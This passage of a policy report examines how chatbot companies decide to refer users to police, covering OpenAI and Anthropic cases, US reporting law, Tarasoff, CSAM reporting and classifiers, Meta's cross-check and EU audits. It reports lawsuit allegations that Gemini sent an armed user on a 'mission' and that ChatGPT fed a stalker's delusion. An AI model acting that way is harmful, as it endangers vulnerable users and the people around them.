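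At ChatGPT's size, the invented detector from the first section would raise about 800,000 flags, so OpenAI might not re-read "every message flagged". Even if it looked only at Canadian accounts, which is all the RCMP would need, it might re-read only those it had banned for violence. That would be a reasonable way to limit the work, but it would skip cases in which a reviewer saw no violation. Unless OpenAI states which cases it re-read, readers won't know what a report of "no further referrals" covers.

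A well-documented re-review would be useful outside Canada too, because it would apply the old and new thresholds to the same files. The number of changed decisions would show how much the new criteria matter in practice. If none changed, the flexible wording would have made no difference to reviewers' decisions.

Solomon also announced that OpenAI would set up a direct contact with the RCMP, consider including Canadian experts in reviews of high-risk cases, and report on its new systems for identifying high-risk and repeat offenders. He said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine that report. This examination is the closest thing to an outside check in OpenAI's commitments to Canada, but the institute would examine a description of the process and has not been promised access to the decisions.

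### Anthropic's referrals

The man Anthropic reported to the San Francisco police told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to Brinsa, and banned the account. A spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked "as intended". As of 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him.

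More than three days passed between the message and the call. Either Anthropic believed that an attack was imminent and took a long time to act, or it did not believe this and was applying a lower threshold than OpenAI's. Both could be defensible, but Anthropic has not said which applies.

The reporter Daniel Boguslaw, citing the San Francisco Standard, writes that Anthropic refused to show police the messages because of an internal policy. That policy protects the user's privacy in one sense, but it leaves officers with only an accusation and a name, so they cannot judge for themselves whether the man sounded serious. He might have been better off if they could have read the messages.

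The Florida woman's case moved faster. She sent her messages on 26 and 27 September, and prosecutors had filed a felony charge by 30 September. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the charge comes under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The statute applies to threats sent in a way that someone else may view. Her lawyers may argue about whether typing to a chatbot counts, since Anthropic's reviewers were the only other people who saw the words.

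The nearest thing to a published threshold is Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September. Constantin reports that it allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is much broader than OpenAI's test, because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only sets out what Anthropic is allowed to do. Reviewers presumably use a narrower standard, since reporting every possible harm to property would mean contacting the police very often.

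Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 uses a stricter standard for emergency disclosures, requiring danger of death or serious physical injury. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes a Tom's Hardware article saying that the report lists no emergency requests from police in that period and does not count referrals that Anthropic makes on its own. The report therefore doesn't show how often the company contacts police.

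Anthropic made at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to police records described in the San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the reports concerned threats that users made in conversations with Claude. The company gave police identifying information about those users even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

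OpenAI's written test requires credibility, so it would exclude some of those five. There is a good reason for the difference, since an employer has to protect its staff. Boguslaw notes that Anthropic's security team told the Wall Street Journal it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. A doubtful threat may be worth reporting if it is the third from the same person. But Anthropic is judging threats against itself. The public can't tell whether a user who threatens a former partner gets the same treatment as one who threatens Anthropic's chief executive, because the nine reports cover only threats against the company.

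### Google, Meta and business accounts

Much less is public about the other large chatbot companies. Google and Meta have policies that let them give user data to the authorities when somebody's life is in danger, but these policies also cover email and social media. The coverage of the 2026 cases includes no count of police referrals over conversations with Google's Gemini or Meta's assistant.

One lawsuit provides limited evidence of Google's approach. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself after long conversations with Gemini, is suing the company. The suit also alleges that Gemini sent Gavalas, armed, on a mission near Miami's airport. Court Watch reports Google's response that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times, though a referral helps only if the user calls. The reported response does not establish whether any Google employee read the conversations.

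These products may also have had cases that were not reported. Threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones that they had handled urgent cases involving other chatbots, but would not name them.

Corporate accounts are another gap, because an AI company can't refer a conversation to police if nobody there sees it. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through a business plan, and the terms of such plans largely keep the AI company from looking at conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that there was "probably no visibility" into them in practice. One specialist said that most of half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces, though that is too small a sample to show much.

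### What the law allows and requires

US law generally allows but does not require a company to report a dangerous user. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which companies must report. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store the public's communications may give the contents to the government. It allows disclosure if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Police do not need a warrant in that case because the company discloses the contents voluntarily.

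Congress removed the word "immediate" from this exception in 2002. OpenAI's requirement of imminence is therefore stricter than the statute, although the statute's condition that disclosure cannot wait has some of the same effect. The exception covers disclosure only to government bodies, so a company would need another legal basis to send a threatening conversation directly to the person named in it. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, because Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and data processing in mind.

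Therapists have a legal duty to protect people from dangerous patients, while chatbot companies are only permitted to report dangerous users. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or should by professional standards determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step.

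The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company can argue that it has no such relationship, no clinical training and no chance to interview the user. Plaintiffs can reply that some people tell a chatbot more than they would tell a therapist, and that the company has the transcript. It is unclear which side would win.

One lawsuit resembles Tarasoff more closely than the Tumbler Ridge case does. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing in California as Jane Doe says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day, and that it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named particular people. She faults the company for failing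 to warn any of them or suspend his access. The names could matter a great deal, because California has limited the therapist's duty mostly to threats against identifiable victims. No public information so far shows that the Tumbler Ridge shooter named anyone in his or her June 2025 conversations.

After the attack, Canadian officials promised to require technology companies to report threats. Solomon said in March that the government was considering stronger privacy rules and protections against online harms, and was working on legislation to replace an online harms bill that never became law. A legal duty to report would take the choice of threshold away from the companies. It would also push them to report doubtful cases, since they would face penalties for failing to report a threat and probably none for reporting unnecessarily.

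### The argument over a lower threshold

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that mandatory reporting with a lower threshold could harm privacy. He argued that people would not want Google to monitor their email and report on it, and he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. The commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots are different because companies design them to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point strongly supports holding companies responsible for what their chatbots write, but it is a weaker reason to report users, whose messages are just as private however the chatbot replies.

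Altman has called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. For therapists, *Tarasoff* already limits that privacy when a patient becomes a serious danger to someone. The comparison therefore supports both protecting users' privacy and making an exception for serious danger. It also suggests that the exception should be narrow and that users should know about it beforehand.

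A mistaken referral to police can lead to physical harm. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collects objections to the policy OpenAI announced in August 2025. One is that armed officers often make a mental-health crisis worse, and police had killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. Another is that someone could pose as an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and have the police raid that person's home. OpenAI has not published a test for its reviewers to identify this kind of hoax, although an account's age and history would help them spot one.

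Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms" and that police often fail to respond properly to the reports they receive. OpenAI has similarly defended its caution by citing the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes families.

Specialists in threat assessment more often see institutions fail to report a threat than report one wrongly. One American practitioner described institutions that document a concern, discuss it, worry about a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it". Mother Jones notes that many mass shootings followed a failure to share information, with a relative, a teacher and an employer each knowing only part of the story. The specialists recommend a team with mental-health and police expertise, which can gather the rest of the information before anyone confronts the person. If every referral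 went to such a team, a lower threshold for referral would do much less harm to innocent users. But a small town may not have one, and a company that refers users around the world can't choose who responds.

Al-Sibai's critics also predicted that monitoring would expand once it existed. OpenAI's policy has since moved in that direction. The company first said it might contact emergency responders about teenagers, then made its criteria for violence more flexible. These changes followed deaths and public pressure, and each may be justified. But a user who relied on the August 2025 wording would have been wrong about the company's practice within months.

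Finally, people may stop confiding in chatbots. A public defender whom Al-Sibai quotes worried about lawyers, who often write about crimes for their clients. Someone who would have talked through violent thoughts may instead keep quiet, and the company would then miss the warning signs that a lower threshold is supposed to catch. Clinicians made the same objection to *Tarasoff*. The size of the effect for chatbots is unknown, but OpenAI and Anthropic could find out by checking whether their users wrote less about violence, or about their own distress, in the weeks after news of the Florida arrest spread widely in early October.

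## Child sexual abuse material: reports required by law

US law requires OpenAI to report any image of child sexual abuse its reviewers find, so they do not have to decide whether anyone is in imminent danger. OpenAI sent about 700 such reports a day in the first half of 2026. In the next quarter, it made a little over two discretionary referrals a day to police about violence.

### What the law requires

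Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online service to report an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

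The word "apparent" leaves reviewers to judge only whether the image seems to show abuse. They do not have to work out why the user has it or what the user will do next.

Under the same section, a company "may" report facts suggesting that someone may be planning or about to commit such an offence. So even in this field, Congress required reports only of offences that seem to have happened, while most violent conversations that worry a reviewer are about possible future acts.

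According to *Title 18, §2258A*, a plain-language summary of current law, a company that files a report must preserve the reported material for a year and may keep it longer. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller. For repeat offences, the limits rise to $1 million for the larger companies and $850,000 for the smaller ones.

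The law sets no fine for reporting too much. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* also bars most lawsuits and criminal charges over how a company reports and stores the material, with an exception for misconduct. A company that is unsure about an image is therefore legally safer reporting it, much as a bank is with a doubtful transaction.

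Companies do not have to look for the material, however, and one that never scans its users' files may never learn of anything it would have to report. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers send too few or none. ROOST is a nonprofit that makes free review software and has an interest in its wider adoption, but the imbalance is what one would expect when companies must report only what they know about.

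Congress had a constitutional reason not to require scanning. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but generally doesn't apply to a company's voluntary searches of its own service. If the law required companies to scan, defendants could argue that every scan was a warrantless government search.

### From an upload to the police

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a chatbot. The company's software first uses hash-matching, which compares the photograph's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprints still match after someone resizes or compresses the file. A match is strong evidence that the image is abuse material, because someone has already examined a copy of it.

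A newly made image has no fingerprint on any list, so the company also needs a classifier that estimates how likely an unfamiliar image is to show abuse. OpenAI has described using a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, along with matching fingerprints, or hashes. OpenAI's child safety team then reports every instance of abuse material to NCMEC. OpenAI says a report may include information about the user and the child as well as the image. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to a law enforcement agency, which investigates.

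Human review should catch the classifier's mistakes before they reach the police. It can also make reports more useful by showing officers, who may have hundreds to read, which cases are the worst. OpenAI files supplemental reports in those cases, including when a child is still being abused.

In the United States, whether a company's staff have viewed a flagged file also affects whether police need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's software matched four email attachments to images that its staff had previously classified as abuse. Google reported the attachments automatically, without any employee opening them, and an investigator then opened them without a warrant. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that this was an unlawful search. Police may repeat a private company's search without a warrant,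 but the investigator went further by viewing the images, whereas Google's software had only compared fingerprints.

Under *Wilson*, police may not need a warrant to open a file if a company reviewer has already opened it and recorded doing so. A missing entry in the company's record can therefore delay an investigation even when the report is correct. Federal appeals courts in other regions have allowed police to open files after a hash match alone, so the rule depends on where the case arises.

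### How many reports OpenAI makes

The 2024 figures in the table come from *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, Briefly's summary of press coverage. The later figures come from OpenAI's own pages.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
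| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's reports grew 79-fold in the first year, but the pieces of content reported grew only 23-fold. It went from several pieces per report to about one, so part of the increase in reports may reflect a change in how it groups content. From 2025 to 2026, both counts rose by about 69%. OpenAI's current transparency page shows only the latest half-year, which leaves out the second half of 2025.

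OpenAI may file several reports about one user, and it may report the same image each time it appears in a different account, so the totals do not show the number of offenders. They also do not measure how much abuse there is, because hotline figures, as ROOST points out, reflect detection and reporting. The figures can rise when companies get better tools even if abuse does not.

These figures are still more informative than OpenAI's total for violence referrals. Because the company reports every instance of child sexual abuse material it identifies, the number of reports shows roughly how much its detection and review found, while the number of violence referrals also depends on a threshold that readers cannot observe.

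### Why a classifier does worse in live use

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for its new CSAM image classifier (OpenAI, 2026). Model cards describe how developers trained and tested a model and where it performs badly. ROOST called this the first model card for a CSAM classifier and noted that it explains why precision on a held-out test set (images kept out of training) can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

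The main reason is that the base rate of abusive images can be much higher in a test set than in live traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half abusive, about 99% of its flags would be right. In 100,000 live uploads, 100 of them abusive, it would flag 90 abusive images and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

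The harmless images in a test set may also differ from those users upload. Its makers can include difficult ones, such as family beach photographs, but they must guess which difficult ones will appear and how often. A service that generates pictures from text will handle a different mix of images than one that stores family albums.

Early users of OpenAI's classifier got different results. At fal, which hosts AI image models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags. According to Newsroom America, invideo AI, which makes a video generator, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, so they are not a direct comparison of the classifier's precision. But they show why a company should measure precision on its own traffic before deciding how many reviewers it needs or whether to report without review.

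Precision does not account for the abusive images a classifier misses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight a large racial gap in the card's results. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as high. If live traffic resembles the test set, a rule that treats every known image alike will still protect Black children less, because the company never learns of the images its software misses.

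OpenAI's card also reports weaker results for the youngest children, and the company has not yet tested the classifier on video. Rodriguez and colleagues cannot tell whether rival classifiers do better, because the companies that make them don't publish similar cards.

### What a fixed rule costs

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, reported in April 2024 that police had more CyberTipline reports than they could investigate and struggled to pick out the ones that would lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect, and some concerned images that people had shared as jokes or in outrage. Companies often did not say whether an employee had viewed the file. After *Wilson*, that omission could force police to seek a warrant before they knew whether the case was serious.

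The reports are poor partly because the statute requires a company to report but lets it decide most of what the report contains. A nearly empty report can therefore satisfy the law.

A mistaken report may harm an innocent person more than it harms the police. In August 2022 The New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals the previous year because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him, and police obtained the account's contents. The police found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

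Human review did not prevent this mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. The reviewers had the photographs but not the nurse's request for them. The father explained this when he appealed, but Google rejected the appeal. A reviewer who is allowed to see only the image can follow the procedure and still report an innocent parent.

Software can also identify an image correctly and implicate the wrong person. *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes cases in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia in which hijackers posted abuse material from other people's social media accounts. Automated systems flagged the material, and prosecutors declined about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. A prosecutor had to read each case before dropping it. Wilde opposes a proposed EU law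 that would increase such referrals, but the 2,300 figure comes from the head of the prosecutors' unit.

Some things have improved since the Stanford report. In May 2024 Congress extended the preservation period from 90 days to a year, which gives overloaded investigators longer to ask for evidence. NCMEC has let companies combine reports about the same viral image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* now advises developers to include details such as device identifiers in their reports, and to settle in advance who reviews reports and who can decide what to do. Companies that want OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them.

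The pressure to report doubtful cases has grown, however. The 2024 law raised the maximum fine for a first offence from $150,000 to as much as $850,000 and set no minimum standard for a useful report. In November 2026, police and nonprofits said they were finding it harder to keep up with the volume of reports (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines*, 2026). AI-generated images add to the problem, because investigators can spend days looking for a child who does not exist.

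### What could apply to violent threats

Having a single national body receive reports would be worth copying. AI companies now choose between the FBI and local police case by case. A national office could notice when two companies reported the same person, which neither company could do alone. It could also have a threat-assessment team, which a small town may lack.

Congress could also extend legal protection for good-faith reports to other kinds of misuse, but it would have to be careful about combining that protection with fines for failing to report. Companies would then have a strong incentive to report every flag. In the first section's hypothetical chatbot example, police would receive about 10,000 reports to find nine dangerous people.

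The trigger for the duty to report CSAM would not work well for threats. There is no list of known threats to match a new message against. NCMEC can often confirm an abuse image by looking at it, but confirming a threat usually takes a visit, which can harm an innocent user.

Congress could instead require a report when a user states specific facts, such as having a gun and a named target. This would have covered the man who threatened Anthropic's chief executive, but it might well have missed the Tumbler Ridge account. Fein and Vossekuil found that attackers had not threatened their targets directly, which also suggests that many dangerous people would never meet this test. Companies would still need to use their own judgment in other cases.

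Automatic preservation would be the easiest feature to adopt for violent threats, but the duty to preserve would have to begin when a person reviews the case. Under the CSAM rule, the year-long duty begins when a company files a report. If Congress copied that rule exactly, a company could lawfully delete the file on a case that reviewers closed without a report, such as the Tumbler Ridge case, the day after deciding not to call the police.

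## Second reviews and outside audits at social media platforms

Social media companies had to decide how to handle flagged posts long before AI companies had to do the same for flagged conversations. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an independent Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. During an inquiry by the Board in 2021 and 2022, Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions on content every day. Even if 99% of them were right, Meta would make a million mistakes a day, according to the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (December 2022).

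Platforms look for such mistakes by having staff review some decisions again. In the European Union, the largest platforms must also hire an outside auditor every year.

### How platforms organise review

Of the posts that Meta removes, software detects the vast majority before any user reports them, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Less clear cases go to human reviewers. Meta orders their queues by the harm a violation could do, so possible hate speech comes before possible spam.

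Front-line reviewers, many of whom work for contractors, can apply only some of Meta's rules. For example, only specialists, who may consider context, can decide that a post breaks the ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials. Regional teams know the local language and politics. Above them, the Early Response Team can apply every rule and grant exceptions, but it relies on the regional teams for translations, so a specialist may judge a threat without having read the original words.

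Urgent cases can move faster. Police can send a platform an emergency request for a user's data when they believe someone is in danger. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports 81,064 US government data requests for the first half of 2025, of which 6%, or about 4,900, were emergencies. Inside Meta, the Early Response Team can take a case straight to senior leaders if it involves a safety risk or leaves little time. Cases that involve legal risks or a possible government block of the service can take the same route, so a threat to a person may compete with a threat to the company for executives' attention.

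Meta checks quality by regularly sampling content to estimate how much violating material remains. Its main public measure is prevalence, the share of all views that were of violating content. Prevalence would be a poor measure for a chatbot, because a conversation about a planned attack may have only one reader.

Meta also uses a system called Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to more reviewers and settles it by majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The gain disappears when all three lack the same fact. Three Google reviewers who had seen the San Francisco father's photographs but not the nurse's request for them might well have agreed on the wrong answer.

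Finally, users can appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), this right covers both people whose posts a platform removes and people who reported a post that the platform left up. Appeals are free, and users have at least six months to file them. Platforms must also publish how many decisions they reversed. Outsiders can therefore challenge a public platform's decision not to act on a report, which is rarely possible with private chatbot conversations.

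### Meta's cross-check system

Meta introduced the system now called cross-check in 2013 to avoid wrongly removing posts where a mistake would have especially serious consequences. It kept lists of accounts belonging to politicians, journalists, celebrities, advertisers and others. Until September 2020 most employees could add an account, and by October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages.

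In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, about the company's cross-check system. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the Journal's account of a 2019 internal review that called the favouritism "not publicly defensible". Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

When Meta's systems flagged an ordinary user's post as breaking a rule, Meta normally removed it. A listed user's post stayed up while a regional team reviewed it. If that team confirmed the violation, the post went to the Early Response Team, which could consult legal, communications and public policy staff or pass the case to company leaders. Including the original flag, a post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it. If a reviewer at any stage found no violation, the process ended and the post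 stayed up.

This design strongly favours inaction. If each reviewer independently gets 10% of cases wrong, a post that breaks the rules has a 34% chance of being wrongly cleared by at least one of the four extra reviewers, while a harmless post has only a one-in-10,000 chance of failing all four reviews. That suited Meta's aim of preventing wrongful removals. An AI lab would create the same bias if it required several approvals to refer a case to police but let any one person close it. If British Columbia's untested account of the Tumbler Ridge decision is right, OpenAI's process worked this way, because a recommendation from the review team was not enough for a referral.

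#### What the Oversight Board found

The Board found that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta's target for the regional teams was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on severity. Anyone could view and share the posts during the wait, and most views come soon after posting. In one case, a Brazilian football star posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent. It drew 56 million views and stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog.

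The backlog existed because Meta had promised more reviews than its staff could do. In a newer form of cross-check, software also selected posts from any user for a second review. Regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first, and if they did not reach a software-selected post within two to four days, Meta enforced the original decision without a second review. Reviewers found 70% to 80% of the software-selected posts they did examine harmless, so Meta was probably removing many legitimate posts because no one had reviewed them in time.

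AI labs also need to decide what happens to a case that nobody reaches, such as one that OpenAI has "deprioritized".

Cross-check also treated users unequally. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the reviewed posts from listed users, but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Listed users also had guaranteed access to reviewers who could make exceptions. The football star lost only the posts, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

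The Board's most useful finding for an auditor is that Meta gave it no evidence of tracking whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that later reviewers found harmless. For listed accounts, this rate ranged from 30% to 90% over different periods. It measures how often later reviewers disagreed with the original flag, but not who was right, so a wrongly cleared post counts as a success.

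The Board also struggled to get information from Meta, which answered 58 of its 74 questions fully, 11 partly and five not at all. Meta refused to hand over the list of protected accounts, citing privacy law. After almost five months, it supplied limited data about each entry, without names. The Board could not tell whether journalists and dissidents in a given country received the same protection as its officials.

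#### What Meta changed

In March 2023, Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five and was still considering one, according to an update to Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). The table compares Meta's detailed answers with what happened later. Most of the later information comes from the progress report that Meta published in March 2026 alongside Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

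| Problem | Meta's answer in 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts stayed up for days | Agreed to set review deadlines; said it already removed some extremely severe content during review | Still developing a measure of how long violating posts spend at each stage |
| Backlog | Agreed to eliminate it | Outstanding backlog cleared, according to the Oversight Board |
| Lists favoured business interests | Agreed to separate business and public-interest accounts where possible; refused to mark protected accounts publicly | Regional teams can nominate accounts; work on independent evaluation continues |
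| No evidence on accuracy | Agreed to work towards a yearly report, without committing to particular figures | Systems can produce the figures; Meta is checking them before deciding what to publish |
| Unknown harm from delay | Refused to publish views of violating posts that cross-check had kept up | No further action |

The Oversight Board has also reported that Meta cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. These exemptions automatically blocked certain penalties for selected accounts without review.

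The tally of accepted recommendations overstates how much Meta agreed to. For example, one proposal would have required at least two employees from different teams to approve each new entry on the lists. Meta declined that requirement because it would take staff away from urgent cases, and offered yearly checks of the lists instead, but it counted the proposal as partly accepted.

As of March 2026, more than three years after the Board's opinion, Meta had not published evidence that second reviews make its decisions more accurate, partly because it first had to change what its systems recorded. Even so, its cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend the system to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. A lab that wants to know how often its second reviews correct mistakes needs to record, from the start, each reviewer's decision and some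 independent judgement of the right answer.

### Europe's duty to report threats to life

Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to report suspected crimes that threaten somebody's life or safety, whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. Once a company becomes aware of information that raises such a suspicion, it must "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities of the EU country concerned and provide all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it must inform the police where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency, or both.

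This threshold is lower than OpenAI's in that the danger need not be imminent. Reviewers still have to judge whether a crime is likely, and a team that thought the Tumbler Ridge user was only fantasising could have decided that Article 18 did not apply. The duty to provide all relevant information would rule out reporting a threat but withholding the messages, as Anthropic reportedly did in San Francisco. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company counts as a hosting service for its users' private conversations.

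Article 18 does not define "promptly", and it does not require a company to record why it decided not to make a report. The yearly audits are therefore the main routine way for an outsider to check whether platforms comply.

### How auditors tested X

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses compliance to "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains. In accounting, this means high but not absolute confidence. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

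*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by the accounting firm BDO, covers the social network X, formerly Twitter, from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. X was responsible for interpreting the law's requirements and developing the benchmarks, and BDO tested whether X met them. The table shows four of the tests, all of which ended in a positive conclusion.

| Obligation | X's benchmark | What BDO did, as published |
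|---|---|---|
| Report threats to life promptly | Within 24 hours | Questioned X, inspected its process and its list of police contacts, and examined items whose description is redacted |
| Enforce rules diligently, objectively and proportionately | "Performed in accordance with X's policies" | Questioned X and read its published rules and policies |
| Confirm receipt of a report of illegal content without undue delay | Within 7 days | Questioned X, inspected the automatic reply and examined redacted items |
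| Publish a yearly report on moderation | Easy to find, understand and process by computer | Checked that the report contained various required kinds of information |

BDO's published test of whether X enforces its rules diligently includes no moderation decisions. BDO asked X whether it enforced its rules properly and confirmed that the rules contained suitable language. X's benchmark also makes the test nearly circular, because a harsh or careless policy would pass if staff followed it.

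For the yearly report, BDO checked which kinds of figures X had published, but none of its eleven listed steps describes recalculating them. The law requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. None of the steps mentions these indicators, so BDO's positive conclusion is little evidence that X's error rates are right.

The Article 18 test comes closest to checking what an outsider would want to know about an AI lab. BDO concluded that X had promptly informed the authorities "where applicable", but redactions hide what items BDO examined, how many there were and how it chose them. If they were reports X had already made to police, the test could show that X reported quickly, but it could not find a threat that reviewers had wrongly closed. To find one, BDO would have had to sample cases that X did not report.

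Sample size also matters. If an auditor reads 25 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of 25 would contain no mistakes. In the first section's invented chatbot example, wrongly closed cases were much rarer, at about 1 in 5,000.

### What BDO could not assess

BDO's conclusions in its Digital Services Act (DSA) audit of X covered 75 obligations. BDO could not test ten of them because the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, was already investigating X over those ten. BDO wrote that it lacked enough documentation about the reasons for the investigation to identify the risks and design its tests. The ten included the obligation most directly related to moderation quality, which is to decide on reports of illegal content in a timely, careful and objective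 way.

X reported that another 14 obligations had not come up during the period, so BDO examined only how X had designed its processes for them. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such users in ten months, and the published report does not explain this. Similarly, if a company records no suspicions about threats, an auditor who relies on its records has nothing to test.

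The remaining 51 conclusions were positive or positive with comments. BDO's overall opinion was still "Negative", solely because of the ten obligations it could not test. Without them, it would have been positive with comments. A reader who saw only the overall opinion might think BDO had found that X broke the law.

In December 2025, about three months after BDO finished its audit, the Commission fined X €120 million over deceptive design, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. All three were among the ten matters BDO had left untested. The audit therefore added nothing on these violations, although the Commission was already investigating them with stronger powers than BDO had.

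Google Play's audit for June 2024 to May 2025 follows a similar pattern. Google (2025) opens with management's own report on the app store's compliance and a list of its determinations for each part of the law, followed by the accountants' assurance report. This arrangement comes from financial auditing, in which a company makes a statement and an auditor tests it. It lets the company be the first to state which obligations apply.

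KPMG (2026), which itself carries out DSA audits, reports that positive opinions across platforms rose from 72% in the first round of audits to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Nearly all the second-round reports came out in late 2025 (Gjorgjiev, 2026). The change could reflect better compliance, benchmarks that are easier to meet, or companies learning what auditors want to see.

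### Criticisms and replies

Zornetta (2026) presents the audits as an answer to a long-standing complaint that platforms' transparency reports serve public relations more than accountability, because nobody can verify them. Critics doubt that the audits solve this problem.

The audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Google (2025) notes that each platform undergoes the audit "at its own expense". An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. A few large firms do much of the work. For example, *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a paper on sampling in DSA audits, cites EY reports on several Google services, Pinterest and others. In its report on X, BDO disclaims responsibility to anyone except X, even though the law requires X to publish the report.

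Defenders can reply that companies pay for their financial audits too, and that the DSA adds safeguards. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but they don't remove the auditor's incentive to keep a client happy from year to year.

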